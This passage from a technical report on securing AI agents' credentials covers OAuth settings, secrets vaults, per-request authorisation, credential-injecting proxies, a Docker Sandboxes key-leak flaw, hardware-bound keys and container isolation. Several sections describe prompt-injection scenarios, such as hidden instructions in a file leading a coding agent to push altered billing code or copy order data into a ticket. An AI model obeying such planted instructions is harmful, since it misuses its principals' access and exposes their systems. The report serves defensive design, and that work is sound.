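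| Identity-provider administrator | Match redirect addresses exactly, without wildcards | Codes sent to an attacker's address |
| Identity-provider administrator | Require PKCE and reject its weak form | Use of intercepted codes |
| Identity-provider administrator | Switch off open registration, or limit the addresses it accepts | Strangers' clients |
| Identity-provider administrator | Require approval before staff connect outside applications | Consent given by mistake |
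| Client developer | Refuse authorization servers that do not support PKCE | Use of intercepted codes |
| Client developer | Name the tool server in each token request | Tokens without a specific audience |
| Client developer | Check the state and the issuer | Forged responses and codes sent to the wrong server |

The right limit on registration depends on who uses the tool server. Maya's company knows which agents its staff run, so it can register those by hand and switch off open registration. A public service can't do this if its operator wants customers to connect with any client they like. Metadata documents are the better option there, together with a consent page that shows the full redirect address and warns about localhost. Zhou and colleagues also suggest a list of permitted address patterns and a limit on how many clients one network address may register. A strict list will block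 some legitimate clients, and the registration limit does little to stop an attacker who needs only one client.

An authorization server that accepts metadata documents fetches them from addresses that strangers supply. Those addresses could be inside the company's network, so the server should refuse private ones. Clients face a similar problem during discovery, because a malicious tool server chooses the addresses they read.

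Requiring administrator approval reduces reliance on each employee's judgement. Entra ID and other identity providers can stop staff from granting access to an outside application until an administrator has reviewed it. For MCP, Auth0 (2026) describes Cross App Access, introduced with the November 2025 version, as a shift of authorization from the individual to the organisation. Auth0 sells identity services and so has an interest in that shift, but the reasoning is sound, since people who approve nearly every prompt are a weak safeguard. One drawback is delay, which may tempt staff to paste an API key into a settings file instead. Another is that mistakes have wider effects, because an administrator who wrongly approves broad scopes for everyone exposes the whole company. Approval also doesn't help when an attacker steals the tokens of an application that the company had good reason to approve,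 which has happened.

A company with many tool servers can put a gateway in front of them that refuses any call without a valid token for the right audience. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft recommends this for servers open to customers. The company then doesn't have to rely on each developer to write the check correctly, provided that the tool servers accept only calls that come through the gateway.

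An operator can test two of these settings in a few minutes with its own accounts. The tool server should reject a valid token that the identity provider issued for another of the company's services. If the company has limited open registration, the authorization server should refuse to register a client whose redirect address is not on the permitted list.

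## What can still fail when secrets are kept in a vault?

Even a tool server with a sound OAuth login usually needs its own credentials, such as a GitHub token. These are normally stored in a secrets vault, which is clearly better than a settings file because the company can see who read each secret and change it in one place. But a vault releases a secret to any program that satisfies its rules, and it doesn't protect the secret after that. The common weaknesses are rules that admit the wrong program and careless handling of the secret after release.

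### How a vault releases a secret

HashiCorp Vault works as follows, and other vaults are broadly similar.

1. A program proves its identity, for example with a password, a certificate or a signed token from the identity provider. The vault compares the proof with a login rule and returns a token of its own.

2. The vault's token carries one or more policies. A policy lists paths, which look like folder addresses, and the operations that the holder may perform on each. The vault refuses everything else.

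3. The program requests a path. For a static secret, such as an API key that somebody typed in, the vault returns a copy of the stored value. For a dynamic secret, the vault logs in to the database with its own privileged account and creates a new username and password.

4. A dynamic secret comes with a lease, which is an identifier and a time limit for that one login. The program can renew the lease up to a maximum or give it up early.

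5. When the lease ends, the vault deletes the login from the database. An administrator can also end one lease early without disturbing other programs.

6. If an administrator has switched on an audit device, which is a destination for log entries, the vault records each request and response there.

A static secret normally has no lease that limits how long it works. For example, the vault can stop handing out a GitHub token, but copies that programs already have will work until somebody revokes the token at GitHub.

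### The first credential

A program that keeps its passwords in a vault still needs a way to log in to the vault. Practitioners call this first credential "secret zero", and anyone who steals it can collect every secret the program is allowed to read. Suppose a team moves twenty API keys from a .env file into a vault, then puts a long-lived vault token in the same .env file. If that token leaks, it exposes all twenty keys, and the vault's log will record the thief's requests under the program's name. Attackers have used a leaked secret to reach the contents of Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud vault.

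The best fix is workload identity. The platform that runs the program identifies it with a short-lived signed token, so nobody has to store a password. Large cloud platforms offer this, but it is harder to set up on a company's own servers. HashiCorp's *Secrets & identity management* blog page lists a post from 22 October 2026 that presents Vault 2.2 as a way to eliminate the first credential on such servers.

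A product that issues identities may not solve the problem of how a program first logs in to the vault. HashiCorp's *Vault Enterprise 2.0 modernizes identity security at scale* describes a feature that issues identity tokens in SPIFFE, a standard format for identifying programs. A program can request a token only after it has logged in to the vault, so it can use the token to prove its identity to other services but not for that first login. In Lynch and Panchal's pattern, the agent still relies on a stored client secret to obtain the token that opens the vault.

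If the platform cannot supply an identity, the company can still limit the damage by making the first credential work only once or only from one network address. That credential should open only the secrets that one program needs.

### Rules that match too much

The vault's login rule on Maya's route names both the tool server and the agent. If it named only the tool server, any application that could get a token for that server could log in under the same rule. On container platforms, a rule can accept programs by name, and an asterisk in place of the name accepts all of them, including a forgotten test container. Each rule should name one audience and one program. An administrator can check this by trying to log in as a different program, which the vault should refuse.

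Asterisks in policies cause similar trouble. A policy for "repo/*" covers every secret under that path, including any added later, so an agent's access can grow without anyone editing its policy. It is safer to list exact paths and keep production secrets under a separate path.

The name of the "read" operation in HashiCorp Vault can also be misleading, because a program gets a database login by reading a path, even if that login can change data. An agent whose policy allows only reading could therefore receive a login like the "readwrite" one in Lynch and Panchal's sample log.

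A vault role that several agents share has the same faults as a shared service account, so each agent should have its own role, even if two of them start with identical policies.

### Old secrets in a new place

Moving a key into a vault does not change the key, so copies that leaked earlier still work. The team should rotate the key as part of the move and store only the new one.

A dynamic secret is better still where the service supports it, but Lynch and Panchal point out that creating a login for each request adds database connections and makes the application depend on the vault being available. A fixed account whose password the vault changes regularly is simpler, but several sessions may use the same login at once, so the records may not show which user a query came from.

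HashiCorp's tutorial *Secure agent permissions with Vault* shows how a static secret can persist in a modern design. In its example, a developer wants a coding agent to review pull requests, and the agent may read only one GitHub token from the vault. HashiCorp says that this design eliminates the risks of persistent credentials. That is true of the agent's access to the vault, but the GitHub token is a stored value. Once the agent has a copy, ending the vault session does not affect it, and only GitHub's settings determine what the token can do and when it expires.

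### A secret in the agent's context

The vault's protection also fails if the model requests the secret. The secret then enters the conversation and spreads like any other credential there, while the audit log shows only one legitimate read. HashiCorp's tutorial suggests OpenCode as the coding agent. OpenCode saves its sessions in a database, so a command that printed the GitHub token would leave a copy there.

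Infisical (2026), which sells a product that keeps credentials away from agents, argues that an attacker can use prompt injection to steal any secret an agent can read. This is a sensible assumption for designers, and the fix is to let the tool server fetch the secret instead of the agent, as on Maya's route. For tools that the agent calls directly, software outside the agent can protect the credential by adding it to outgoing requests.

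### Logs that cannot identify the user

An audit log is useful only if someone switched it on before the incident and its entries identify the user each request was made for. Lynch and Panchal's login rule takes the user's name from the token, so the sample entry for the vault login contains Bob's email address. If the rule took the agent's identifier instead, every entry would name the agent, and an investigator could not tell Maya's requests from anyone else's.

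With good logs, an investigator can trace a change in the database back to the user whose request led to it. Suppose the database records show that a login with a random name deleted some orders. The investigator searches the vault's log for the keyed hash of that name and finds the entry showing which role produced the login. That entry also contains a correlation ID, a label the application attached to every step of the request. The investigator can use this ID to find the entry with the user's name.

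The application chooses the correlation ID, so a compromised application could send a false one. The ID should be used to link log entries, not to prove who made a request. Lynch and Panchal also advise keeping personal information out of the ID, although their sample ID ends in the name "Bob".

The audit log should go to a separate system that the vault's administrators cannot edit. HashiCorp Vault stops answering requests if it cannot write to at least one audit device, so it needs at least two. With only one, a full disk can stop every agent, and someone in a hurry may turn logging off.

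### HashiCorp's features for agents

In 2026 HashiCorp added features that address several of these weaknesses. An agent must be listed in a registry of approved agents before it can use an OAuth token at the vault. Ceiling policies limit what an agent may do when it works for a person. For per-request authorisation, an "authorization_details" entry in the token lists the paths and operations the agent needs for a particular task. According to HashiCorp, when an agent acts for a user, the vault by default allows a request only if the user's permissions, the agent's ceiling policy and these details all permit it.

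The agent presents the identity provider's token directly with each request, and the vault's own token disappears when the request ends. That removes one of the five credentials on Maya's route, but the identity provider's token still works until it expires. HashiCorp's tutorial describes lifetimes of minutes, but the sample token in its login test is valid for exactly 24 hours. A company that copies the example should check the lifetime its identity provider sets.

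HashiCorp opened these features to selected customers in May 2026 and to all Enterprise customers as a preview in June (*Advancing AI agent security in Vault*). They then became generally available in Vault Enterprise 2.1. IBM (2026), which owns HashiCorp, announced further additions in October, and HashiCorp's *Artificial intelligence* blog page lists two previews from the same week.

| Feature | Status by the end of October 2026 |
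|---|---|
| Agent registry, ceiling policies, per-request authorisation | Generally available from Vault Enterprise 2.1 |
| SPIFFE identity tokens for programs | Generally available from Vault Enterprise 2.0 |
| Agents' own accounts, with automatic credential renewal | Part of Vault 2.2 |
| Secure Hub, a central view of several vaults | Public preview |
| Vault Arc, for what HashiCorp terms "emerging workloads" | Public preview |

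HashiCorp's descriptions disagree on whether an agent's ordinary policies limit the requests it makes for a user. The May announcement counts them among the limits, but the later tutorial says that the vault ignores them and applies only the agent's ceiling. If an administrator relied on the announcement and restricted the ordinary policies, the change might have had no effect on these requests, so the limits belong in the ceiling. The registry also adds two default policies to each agent's ceiling unless someone opts out, and these need checking too.

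The other disagreement is about tokens without authorization details. HashiCorp's tutorial, written for a beta version, says such a token can do anything that both the user's permissions and the ceiling allow. The released version rejects these tokens by default, which is safer. Administrators can make the details optional while they adapt older applications, but the risk is that nobody turns the requirement back on afterwards.

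### One delegated request

Suppose Maya may read orders, read payroll and write tickets, while the agent may at most read orders, read tickets and write tickets. If the agent acted as Maya, it could read payroll, which the company never intended. If it used only its own account, it could show Maya tickets that she may not read. If the vault requires both sets of permissions to allow an action, the agent can only read orders and write tickets for Maya.

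| Action | Maya | Agent's ceiling | Agent acting for Maya | Token for one order lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read payroll | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read tickets | No | Yes | No | No |
| Write tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column adds per-request authorisation. Maya asks about one order, so the token's details list only permission to read orders. If a hidden instruction then tells the agent to copy the order into a ticket, the vault refuses to release the login for writing tickets. An attacker also couldn't get access to payroll by adding it to the details, because the ceiling excludes it.

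This can be inconvenient. The agent can file a ticket for Maya but cannot check whether one already exists, because she is not allowed to read tickets. The company should decide whether Maya needs that access. Raising the agent's ceiling would not help, since it already allows the agent to read tickets.

This arrangement also depends on how the company divides its database logins. The vault controls which login the agent's tool server receives, and the database enforces what that login can do. The company needs one role that can only read orders and another that can only write tickets. If a single "readwrite" role does both, the vault cannot grant one kind of access without the other, however precise its policies look. The tool server should also give up each lease when it has finished using it. If it keeps the order login while it obtains the ticket login, it again has everything in the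 fourth column.

### When a role is wider than a transaction

If a role is based on Maya's groups, the agent gets every permission her job allows, whatever she asked it to do. Graham (2026), in *Binding RAR to Vault*, argues that this is too broad, because one conversation with an agent may include checking a balance, transferring money and filing a tax form. Graham proposes tying each credential to one approved action through Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), the standard that defines the "authorization_details" entry.

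Graham designs identity products at IBM, and he demonstrated the idea with IBM's identity provider and an extension for HashiCorp Vault.

1. A user asks a banking agent to move $1,000 from a current account to savings. The agent asks the identity provider for a token and includes a description of the transfer.

2. The identity provider shows the details on the user's phone. After the user approves, it issues a token that contains them.

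3. The agent sends the token to the vault extension. The extension reads the type of request and the action, "transfer funds", and looks the pair up in a table of permitted actions. If the pair is missing, it refuses.

4. The extension creates a database user that can add and change rows in two tables, accounts and transactions. The agent makes the transfer with this login.

5. The vault deletes the database user. The whole database sequence takes about 108 milliseconds, with a five-minute limit in case something goes wrong.

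The token's identifier appears in the records of the identity provider, the vault and the database, so an investigator can match the approval to the transfer with one search. This traceability and the short life of the login are advantages over a group role.

Graham's claim that the login could only "move two amounts and write one audit row" is, though, too strong. The extension chooses permissions by type and action and ignores the amount, so transfers of different amounts get the same database permissions, as Graham notes. While the login exists, a faulty or hostile agent could change the balance of any account in the table. The credential is therefore specific to a kind of action rather than to the transaction the user approved. To enforce the $1,000 limit, the database or a small payment service would have to compare the transfer with the approved details.

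Anyone who adopts the design should also confirm that some component verifies the signature on the token containing the approval, or else a compromised agent might be able to alter the approval. Graham says that the extension does not authenticate this token because the vault's login has already done so, but in his demonstration the agent logs in with a separate identity token.

For a company like Maya's, separate roles for reading orders and writing tickets would bring much of the benefit with less work. The company can reserve approval of each transaction for payments and deletions.

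### Flaws in the vault software

Careful settings do not help if the vault fails to enforce them. In 2025 the security firm Cyata published 14 flaws in widely used vaults, nine in HashiCorp Vault and five in CyberArk's Conjur line. It found the HashiCorp flaws by reading the source code for places where two components interpreted the same input differently.

| Kind of flaw | Product | What made it reachable |
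|---|---|---|
| Weak limits on guessing passwords and usernames | HashiCorp Vault | Login by password, either in the vault or through a company directory |
| A way around the second login factor | HashiCorp Vault | Directory login that used usernames as identities, with the second factor set per user or group |
| Reuse or guessing of one-time codes | HashiCorp Vault | One-time codes as the second factor |
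| One machine posing as another | HashiCorp Vault | Login by a specific pinned certificate, and theft of its private key |
| An administrator gaining unlimited rights | HashiCorp Vault | Permission to edit the policies of identities |
| Running an attacker's code on the vault | Both | Other flaws in the same list, used in sequence |
| Login without valid credentials | Conjur | Login based on Amazon cloud identities; in one variant, a misconfigured network device |

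Two of the settings still deserve attention. A pinned certificate is a first credential, and Cyata found that a thief with one machine's private key could also obtain other machines' access. The flaw that bypassed the second factor affected only a particular combination of settings, but an administrator could have chosen that combination for good reasons. These are software flaws by Scarfone and Mell's definitions, but the configuration determined who was exposed to them.

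Cyata describes all 14 flaws as high-severity, but its own list scores only six of them at 7 or more out of 10, where the "high" range begins, and the mildest at 3.7. Still, The Hacker News reports that an attacker could have combined the Conjur flaws to take over the vault without a password or token, and that two of the HashiCorp flaws had existed for more than eight years. Cyata sells identity security for agents, so it gains from alarming findings, but both vendors fixed the flaws after Cyata reported them in May 2025, and Cyata waited for the fixes before publishing.

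An administrator can close these holes by updating. Cyata also recommends limiting which machines can connect to the vault, since an attacker can't exploit most of the flaws without connecting to it. The vault's log may not reveal every attack. The Hacker News describes a HashiCorp Vault feature that an attacker could have used to exchange messages without leaving an audit record. Records from the databases and services that the secrets open can help reveal attacks missing from the vault's log.

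### The 1Password breach

In November 2026 an attacker got into the systems of 1Password, a company whose password manager stores secrets for people and businesses. 1Password (2026) says it began investigating on 19 November. The attacker had used an employee's GitHub account to copy source code and push malicious code to the company's backend services. The malicious code downloaded account records for some customers, including names and email addresses. The attacker also reached 1Password's software build and release system, which held infrastructure secrets.

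According to 1Password, the attacker could not reach the contents of customers' vaults because only customers hold the decryption keys. Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026) reports that the company has not explained how the attacker took over the employee's GitHub account, how many users the theft affected or when it shut the intruder out. This version of events comes from 1Password itself, although the company has hired outside experts to validate its response.

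If the account is right, the customers' secrets stayed safe because of where the keys were kept. This protection is harder to combine with the arrangement on Maya's route. HashiCorp Vault must read its stored secrets to release them to programs, and it needs its own privileged accounts to create database logins. An attacker who controls a running server of this kind may therefore get much more than names and email addresses. Even with customer-held keys, an unattended agent needs a way to decrypt its secrets, so the company has another first credential to protect.

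The attacker could reach secrets in 1Password's build system, though not in its customers' vaults, and the company had to replace any that might have leaked. Companies that run their own vaults face a similar risk from the code that configures those vaults. Lynch and Panchal recommend keeping vault policies in Git, and HashiCorp lets administrators define agent registrations and ceilings in the same kind of files. This makes changes easy to review, but anyone who can change those files and have the system apply them can raise an agent's ceiling. Changes to that repository should need a second person's approval, and the support agent's GitHub token should not have access to it.

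## Can an agent use a credential without holding it?

A vault cannot protect a secret after releasing it. A credential-injecting proxy avoids this problem by keeping the secret away from the agent. The proxy runs outside the agent's environment, intercepts outgoing requests and adds the real credential to the approved ones. With such a proxy, the support agent at Maya's company could file a bug on GitHub without having a GitHub token in its container.

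### How the proxy adds the credential

Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents on a developer's computer, works this way. Each agent gets a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the proxy runs outside it. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the process, which has five main steps.

1. The developer stores the real key outside the microVM, usually in the keychain, where the operating system keeps passwords. The developer can also store a reference to an entry in a password manager or a cloud vault. Docker's software then fetches the key when the proxy needs it and, by default, keeps it for 55 minutes.

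2. Inside the microVM, the agent has only a placeholder, a meaningless value such as "proxy-managed". It sends a request with the placeholder where the key belongs.

3. The proxy intercepts the request and compares its destination with the addresses on record for each service. Anthropic's key has four permitted addresses and GitHub's has six.

4. If the destination matches, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

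5. The service's response travels back through the proxy to the agent.

If the agent prints its environment, or somebody commits its settings file, only the placeholder leaks. Corvic's Security Vault uses no placeholder. The agent's code names a connector, a stored entry with the address and credential for one service, and the proxy adds the credential.

The proxy is itself a sensitive program. It has access to every key, and because it must decrypt an encrypted request to change part of it, it can read whatever the agent exchanges with that service. On Linux machines without a keychain, which include many servers, Docker stores the keys in a file protected by file permissions. An agent running outside the microVM under the same account could read that file and take the keys.

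### Three properties that the proxy needs

The agent must not be able to read the credential in its environment, its files or its own requests. Some of Docker's settings remove this protection. When a developer logs in through OAuth, the proxy normally keeps the new tokens from the service's response and passes placeholders to the agent. A kit, a packaged configuration that can add tools, files, network rules and credential settings to an agent, can switch this off with the "passthrough" option, and the real tokens then enter the microVM. The proxy also can't manage OAuth logins for third-party agents, so a login inside the microVM stores the real token there. Docker recommends a stored API key for those agents if the service offers one.

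The proxy must also send the credential only to approved addresses, a restriction known as destination binding. Without it, an attacker who misleads the agent could have the proxy attach the real key to a request to the attacker's own server. The list of approved addresses should therefore be short, and a single wildcard can cover many addresses. It also matters where in the request the proxy puts the key. Docker's experimental "custom secrets" replace the placeholder wherever it appears in a request, including the body. A service may store or repeat the body's contents, which might let the agent read the real key. Putting the key in an authorization header carries less of this risk.

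The third property is that the agent can't reach any other identity. Many cloud machines have an internal metadata address that gives cloud credentials to any program on the machine that requests them. An agent that can reach this address can get a working credential without going through the proxy.

A company has to decide which agents may use each key. Docker makes service keys available to every sandbox by default, but a developer can assign a key to a single sandbox. If a company runs a billing agent and a coding agent on the same machine, assigning each key to its own agent's sandbox stops the coding agent from making requests with the billing agent's key.

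### Corvic's test of its own proxy

Kenney and colleagues tested these properties in Corvic's product on 27 September 2026. They ran two experiments from inside the environment where agents' code runs, one with a GitHub connector and the other with a connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics. They wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance.

The positive control, a GitHub request that was expected to succeed, did so even though the code sending it contained no token. This control was needed because an environment with no network connection would also leak nothing. The negative controls were requests that should not carry a credential. Three "echo" services, which return a copy of whatever they receive, returned no authorization header. OpenAI's service returned a missing-authentication error, even while the GitHub connector was active.

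The researchers also searched for credentials inside the environment. None of its 20 environment variables resembled a secret, and none of the 12 file locations they checked existed. Requests to Amazon's and Google's cloud metadata addresses went unanswered for six seconds, which they counted as a pass. All 16 scored probes had the expected result.

The FRED connector did not work. FRED expects the key as part of the web address, but the connector was configured to send it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately from the 16 probes, so that a broken connector would count as neither a security pass nor a security failure. The fault weakens the results of the file searches and metadata requests, which ran only in the FRED experiment. No authenticated request succeeded there, so nothing confirmed that the proxy had a working key to hide.

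The test shows that the mechanism can work, at least for GitHub. It covered one product, in one company's account, on one day, so it doesn't show how often such proxies work elsewhere. It also can't establish that the product is safe, because a test finds only the problems that its designers looked for, and these designers work for the company that sells the product. Kenney and colleagues list several things they did not test, including redirects, OAuth token renewal and an attacker who controls an approved destination. Their search for secrets relied on known formats, so it could have missed a secret in an unusual format.

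An article on DZone describes a similar test of Docker's proxy, in which the boundary held in all seven probes while an agent was working. Neither test appears to have covered configuration changes made after a developer's approval, and Docker's software later turned out to have a flaw in how it handled them.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

The first time a developer runs certain third-party kits, Docker Sandboxes prompts them to specify which service's key the kit may use and which addresses may receive it. It saves the answer for later runs. According to Docker's documentation, it prompts the developer again if a kit requests an address they have not approved.

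From version 0.43.0 until 0.55.0, the proxy did not enforce the saved addresses for these kits. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains that later runs checked only whether the developer had approved the service. If the kit's owner, or someone who had taken over the kit, changed the address in an update, the proxy would send the real key to the new address without asking. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-136998.

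Stricter isolation would not have helped, because the agent did not have to escape from its microVM or see the key. The first property held, but the second failed. According to Docker's description, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces, the flaw can be exploited only if the developer has already approved the service and then starts the altered kit. Those conditions exclude many users, but people who rely on third-party kits start them routinely and rarely read each update.

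Peyton Kennedy, who found the flaw, describes it in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that it affected 13 services that share the same code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with an Anthropic test key, and PCQuest notes that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

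SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the log did not record that the proxy had added a key, so a theft looked like an ordinary permitted connection. A log that also named the credential, as Kenney and colleagues recommend, could have revealed a theft.

Endor Labs rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 (high), according to Faisal (2026) in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*, while Docker rated it 5.6 (medium). According to Intruder's breakdown, Docker's score reflects a serious loss of confidential data but is lower because the attack is local, needs particular conditions and depends on an action by the user. It also counts no harm to any system beyond the vulnerable one, which seems generous, since a stolen GitHub token opens every repository it covers. Endor Labs sells tools for checking third-party code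 and Docker sells the affected product, so each had a reason to prefer its own score. A team that runs third-party kits with broad keys should plan around the higher score.

Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The proxy now enforces the approved addresses for both API keys and OAuth logins, and it treats an approval with no address as missing. Users should update, review their approvals, and replace any key that an altered kit might have exposed. They cannot tell from the log whether a key leaked, so the service's own usage and billing records are a better place to check.

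Updating fixes this flaw, but a later version or another company's proxy could have a similar one. A team can test its own proxy with a worthless key. The team approves one address, changes the configuration to a second address it controls, and confirms that the proxy either prompts for approval again or withholds the key. This check is worth repeating after each major update.

### Keys that cannot leave the hardware

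The stolen keys in the Docker case would have been useful because they are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. A second approach replaces bearer tokens with keys that nobody can copy. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a design based on passkeys, which let people sign in to websites with a fingerprint or a phone instead of a password.

A passkey is a pair of keys. The private key normally stays in a protected chip on the user's device, and the website stores only the public key. To log the user in, the website sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature. The browser determines which site is asking, so a fake website can't obtain a signature that the real one would accept. Passkeys don't suit agents directly, because a person has to approve each login.

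Ganesan's design gives the agent similar keys under the control of a separate program, the authenticator.

1. The authenticator creates a key pair for one service. The private key stays in the computer's secure hardware, and the service stores the public key.

2. A person uses their own passkey to sign a mandate. This is a statement of which services and actions the agent may use, which actions need fresh approval, and when the permission ends.

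3. When the agent wants to act, the service sends a challenge. The host, which controls the agent's connections, reads the service's address from the live connection. The model cannot supply or change that address.

4. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If the action needs approval, it sends a summary to the person's phone. It then signs a statement that contains the address, the challenge, the action and a counter.

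5. The service checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived access token tied to the same key. The agent's side must prove with each request that it has access to the key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it on another machine.

If a kit or a hidden instruction directed such an agent to a hostile server, the server would not receive a reusable key. The authenticator has no key for that address. Even if the attacker captured a signature meant for GitHub, it would contain GitHub's address and a challenge that works only once.

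Ganesan derives the design from four classes of failure that he identifies in five incidents from 2025 and 2026.

| Failure class | What goes wrong | Response in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient bearer secrets | The agent and other programs on the computer can read credentials that work from anywhere | A separate hardware-held key for each service |
| Controls inside the agent | Safeguards run in the process that they should restrict, so text that misleads the agent can also disable them | A separate program enforces the limits |
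| Over-broad scope | Credentials permit more, and last longer, than the task requires | A mandate with named actions and an end date |
| Missing attribution | Services cannot tell the agent from its user or link an action to whoever authorised it | A signed record of each action, linked to the mandate |

In his view, vaults and proxies solve only part of the first problem, because the secret behind them is still a bearer token. He is right that a key leaked from the proxy works anywhere, but this is a little harsh, because a proxy also enforces its rules outside the agent, which helps with the second problem.

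Nobody has built the full design, so there are no measurements of whether it works, how fast it is or whether people would tolerate it. Ganesan argues informally that it resists four threats: text planted for the agent to read, malicious code on the same computer, a hostile server, and tampered software in a cloud environment. He excludes attackers with administrator rights on the developer's machine.

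He also expects that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents: a worm that stole publishing tokens, a malicious package that searched developers' computers for credentials, and an attack in which a pull-request title made coding agents reveal secrets. He expects it would have limited the damage in the other two. One involved an agent that copied private code into a public pull request, and the other involved a set of flaws that let material in a repository bypass agents' safeguards.

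The estimate for the malicious package looks too optimistic. Ganesan reasons that the computer would have had no credentials on disk, but his design removes only the agent's credentials, so the developer's own logins could still be there. The authenticator signs only for processes that it launched, which excludes unrelated malware. But a malicious package that the agent installed would run as one of the agent's processes, so it could probably request any signature that the mandate allows without fresh approval. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process asked for a signature.

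Adoption is another obstacle, because a service has to verify these signatures before they can replace its keys. For services that don't, the authenticator would fetch an ordinary token and keep it from the model, much as a proxy does. Companies can already use one part of the design, a method called DPoP that ties a token to a key. It has been a published standard since 2023 and works wherever both the company's identity provider and the service support it.

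### What a misled agent can still do

Neither approach checks whether a request is a good idea. If the agent follows an instruction hidden in a file, the proxy still adds the credential and a hardware key still signs, as long as the destination and action are within the limits.

A coding agent can use a developer's SSH key without holding it. Developers use SSH to log in to remote computers and often to send code to GitHub. An SSH agent, which is not an AI agent, is a small program that holds a developer's private keys and signs login requests for other programs. If one is running on the developer's computer, Docker Sandboxes makes it available inside the microVM so that the coding agent can push code. Programs in the microVM can request signatures but cannot read or copy the key.

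Suppose an engineer at Maya's company asks a coding agent to tidy up a demonstration project, and a file in the project contains a hidden instruction to alter the billing software. The agent asks for a signature, logs in to GitHub as the engineer and pushes the change. GitHub accepts it if the engineer has write access to the billing repository. The private key never leaves the engineer's computer, and GitHub is an approved destination.

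On its blog, Docker calls a forwarded SSH agent a live credential and notes that code inside the sandbox can use the key for as long as the sandbox runs. This is still better than having the key stolen, because the access ends with the session. But billing code altered during the session stays in the repository until somebody notices it.

The company can reduce the risk by forwarding the SSH agent only for work that needs it, and by loading only a key that opens the one repository involved. Network rules can also block SSH connections during work on untrusted code. Another option is to push over HTTPS, because those requests pass through the proxy, which can read them, whereas Docker's rules for SSH match only the address and port.

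Kenney and colleagues scored how much their own proxy reduces eight threats, on a scale that runs up to 25. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt falls from 25 to 4. Prompt injection falls from 25 to 12, and an overly powerful connector falls only from 20 to 15, because hiding a token does not change what it permits. They write that the scores for these last two threats fall least, but in their table the score for a misconfigured connector changes less than either, although these two have the highest remaining scores. All the scores are the company's own judgements. Running an established prompt-injection test against the product, which the researchers recommend as a next step, would give better evidence.

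For the remaining risk, they mainly recommend authorising each action outside the model, with fixed rules about the operation, the resource, the amount of data and the user's rights. The proxy is a convenient place for some of these rules because it already handles every request. It could allow the support agent only to create issues in the billing software's repository, even if the token permits other GitHub operations. Somebody has to write and maintain such rules for each service, and a rule about operations does not restrict what the agent writes. If that repository is public, a misled agent could still put a customer's address in an issue, so the company should have a person approve the text before the agent posts it.

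## Which container and network settings undo the isolation?

A credential-injecting proxy keeps a key away from an agent only while the agent cannot reach the part of the machine where the proxy runs, and its rules apply only to traffic that passes through it. Both conditions depend on the agent's environment, usually a container, and one careless setting can remove most of a container's protection.

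### What a container separates

The kernel gives the processes in a container a restricted view of the machine. They have their own list of running programs, their own network address and their own files, which come from the image and include any secret left in it. A program in the support agent's container therefore cannot open the host machine's files or stop its programs. The kernel can also cap the container's memory and processor time, but Docker sets no caps by default, so an agent stuck in a loop can slow down everything else on the machine.

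Containers still share the host's kernel. To open a file or send data, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and the same kernel code handles these requests for the host and all its containers. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on running agents in microVMs, points out that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects all of them.

The isolation can therefore fail through a misconfiguration or through a flaw in the software that enforces it.

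### Settings that remove a boundary

| Setting | What it removes | Safer value |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | Nearly every restriction on the container's processes | Off |
| Mounted container-runtime socket | The barrier between the agent and everything else that the runtime controls | Not mounted |
| Mounted host folders | The separation of files, for those folders | The project folder only, read-only where possible |
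| Running as root | A barrier that still helps when another one fails | An ordinary user who cannot gain further rights |
| Added capabilities | The limit on one particular power of the root user | Drop all, then restore the few that the program needs |
| Host networking | The separation of networks | The container's own network |
| Automatically mounted Kubernetes token | The barrier between the agent and the system that manages the containers | Automatic mounting off |
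| Reachable cloud metadata address | The barrier between the agent and the machine's cloud identity | Blocked |

Privileged mode removes the most isolation. It gives the container all the powers of root (the Linux administrator account), opens the host's devices to it and turns off the usual filters on system calls. People often use it to get rid of a program's permission error. The program usually needs only one device or one power, which the operator can grant separately.

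The container runtime is the software that starts and stops containers. Docker's runtime receives commands from other programs through a socket, which is a special file. A coding agent often has good reason to use this socket, such as building an image or starting a test database. But the runtime normally has root privileges on the host, so anyone who can send it commands effectively controls the machine. *Isolation layers*, a page of Docker's documentation, warns that mounting the socket would give the agent full access to the user's environment. Mounting it read-only doesn't help, because that protects only the file, and the agent can still send commands to the runtime. Docker's own sandboxes avoid the problem by running a separate, private copy of the runtime inside each microVM.

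Mounted folders are harder to avoid, because a coding agent needs the project it works on. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* advises adding other folders only when the agent needs them, since each one expands what it can read or change. A user's home folder is the worst choice, because it usually contains login files for other services. Docker also warns about hard links, which give the same file more than one name. If a file in the project has another name elsewhere on the computer, the agent can change it through the project folder, and rules based on a file's location won't catch this.

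Root inside a container is normally the same user as root on the host, although the container's other restrictions still apply. User namespaces change this by mapping the container's users to unprivileged users on the host. Running as root does not by itself let a process escape, but it makes an escape more likely when something else goes wrong. Agents often use root to install packages, and a team can meet most of that need by putting the packages in the image beforehand.

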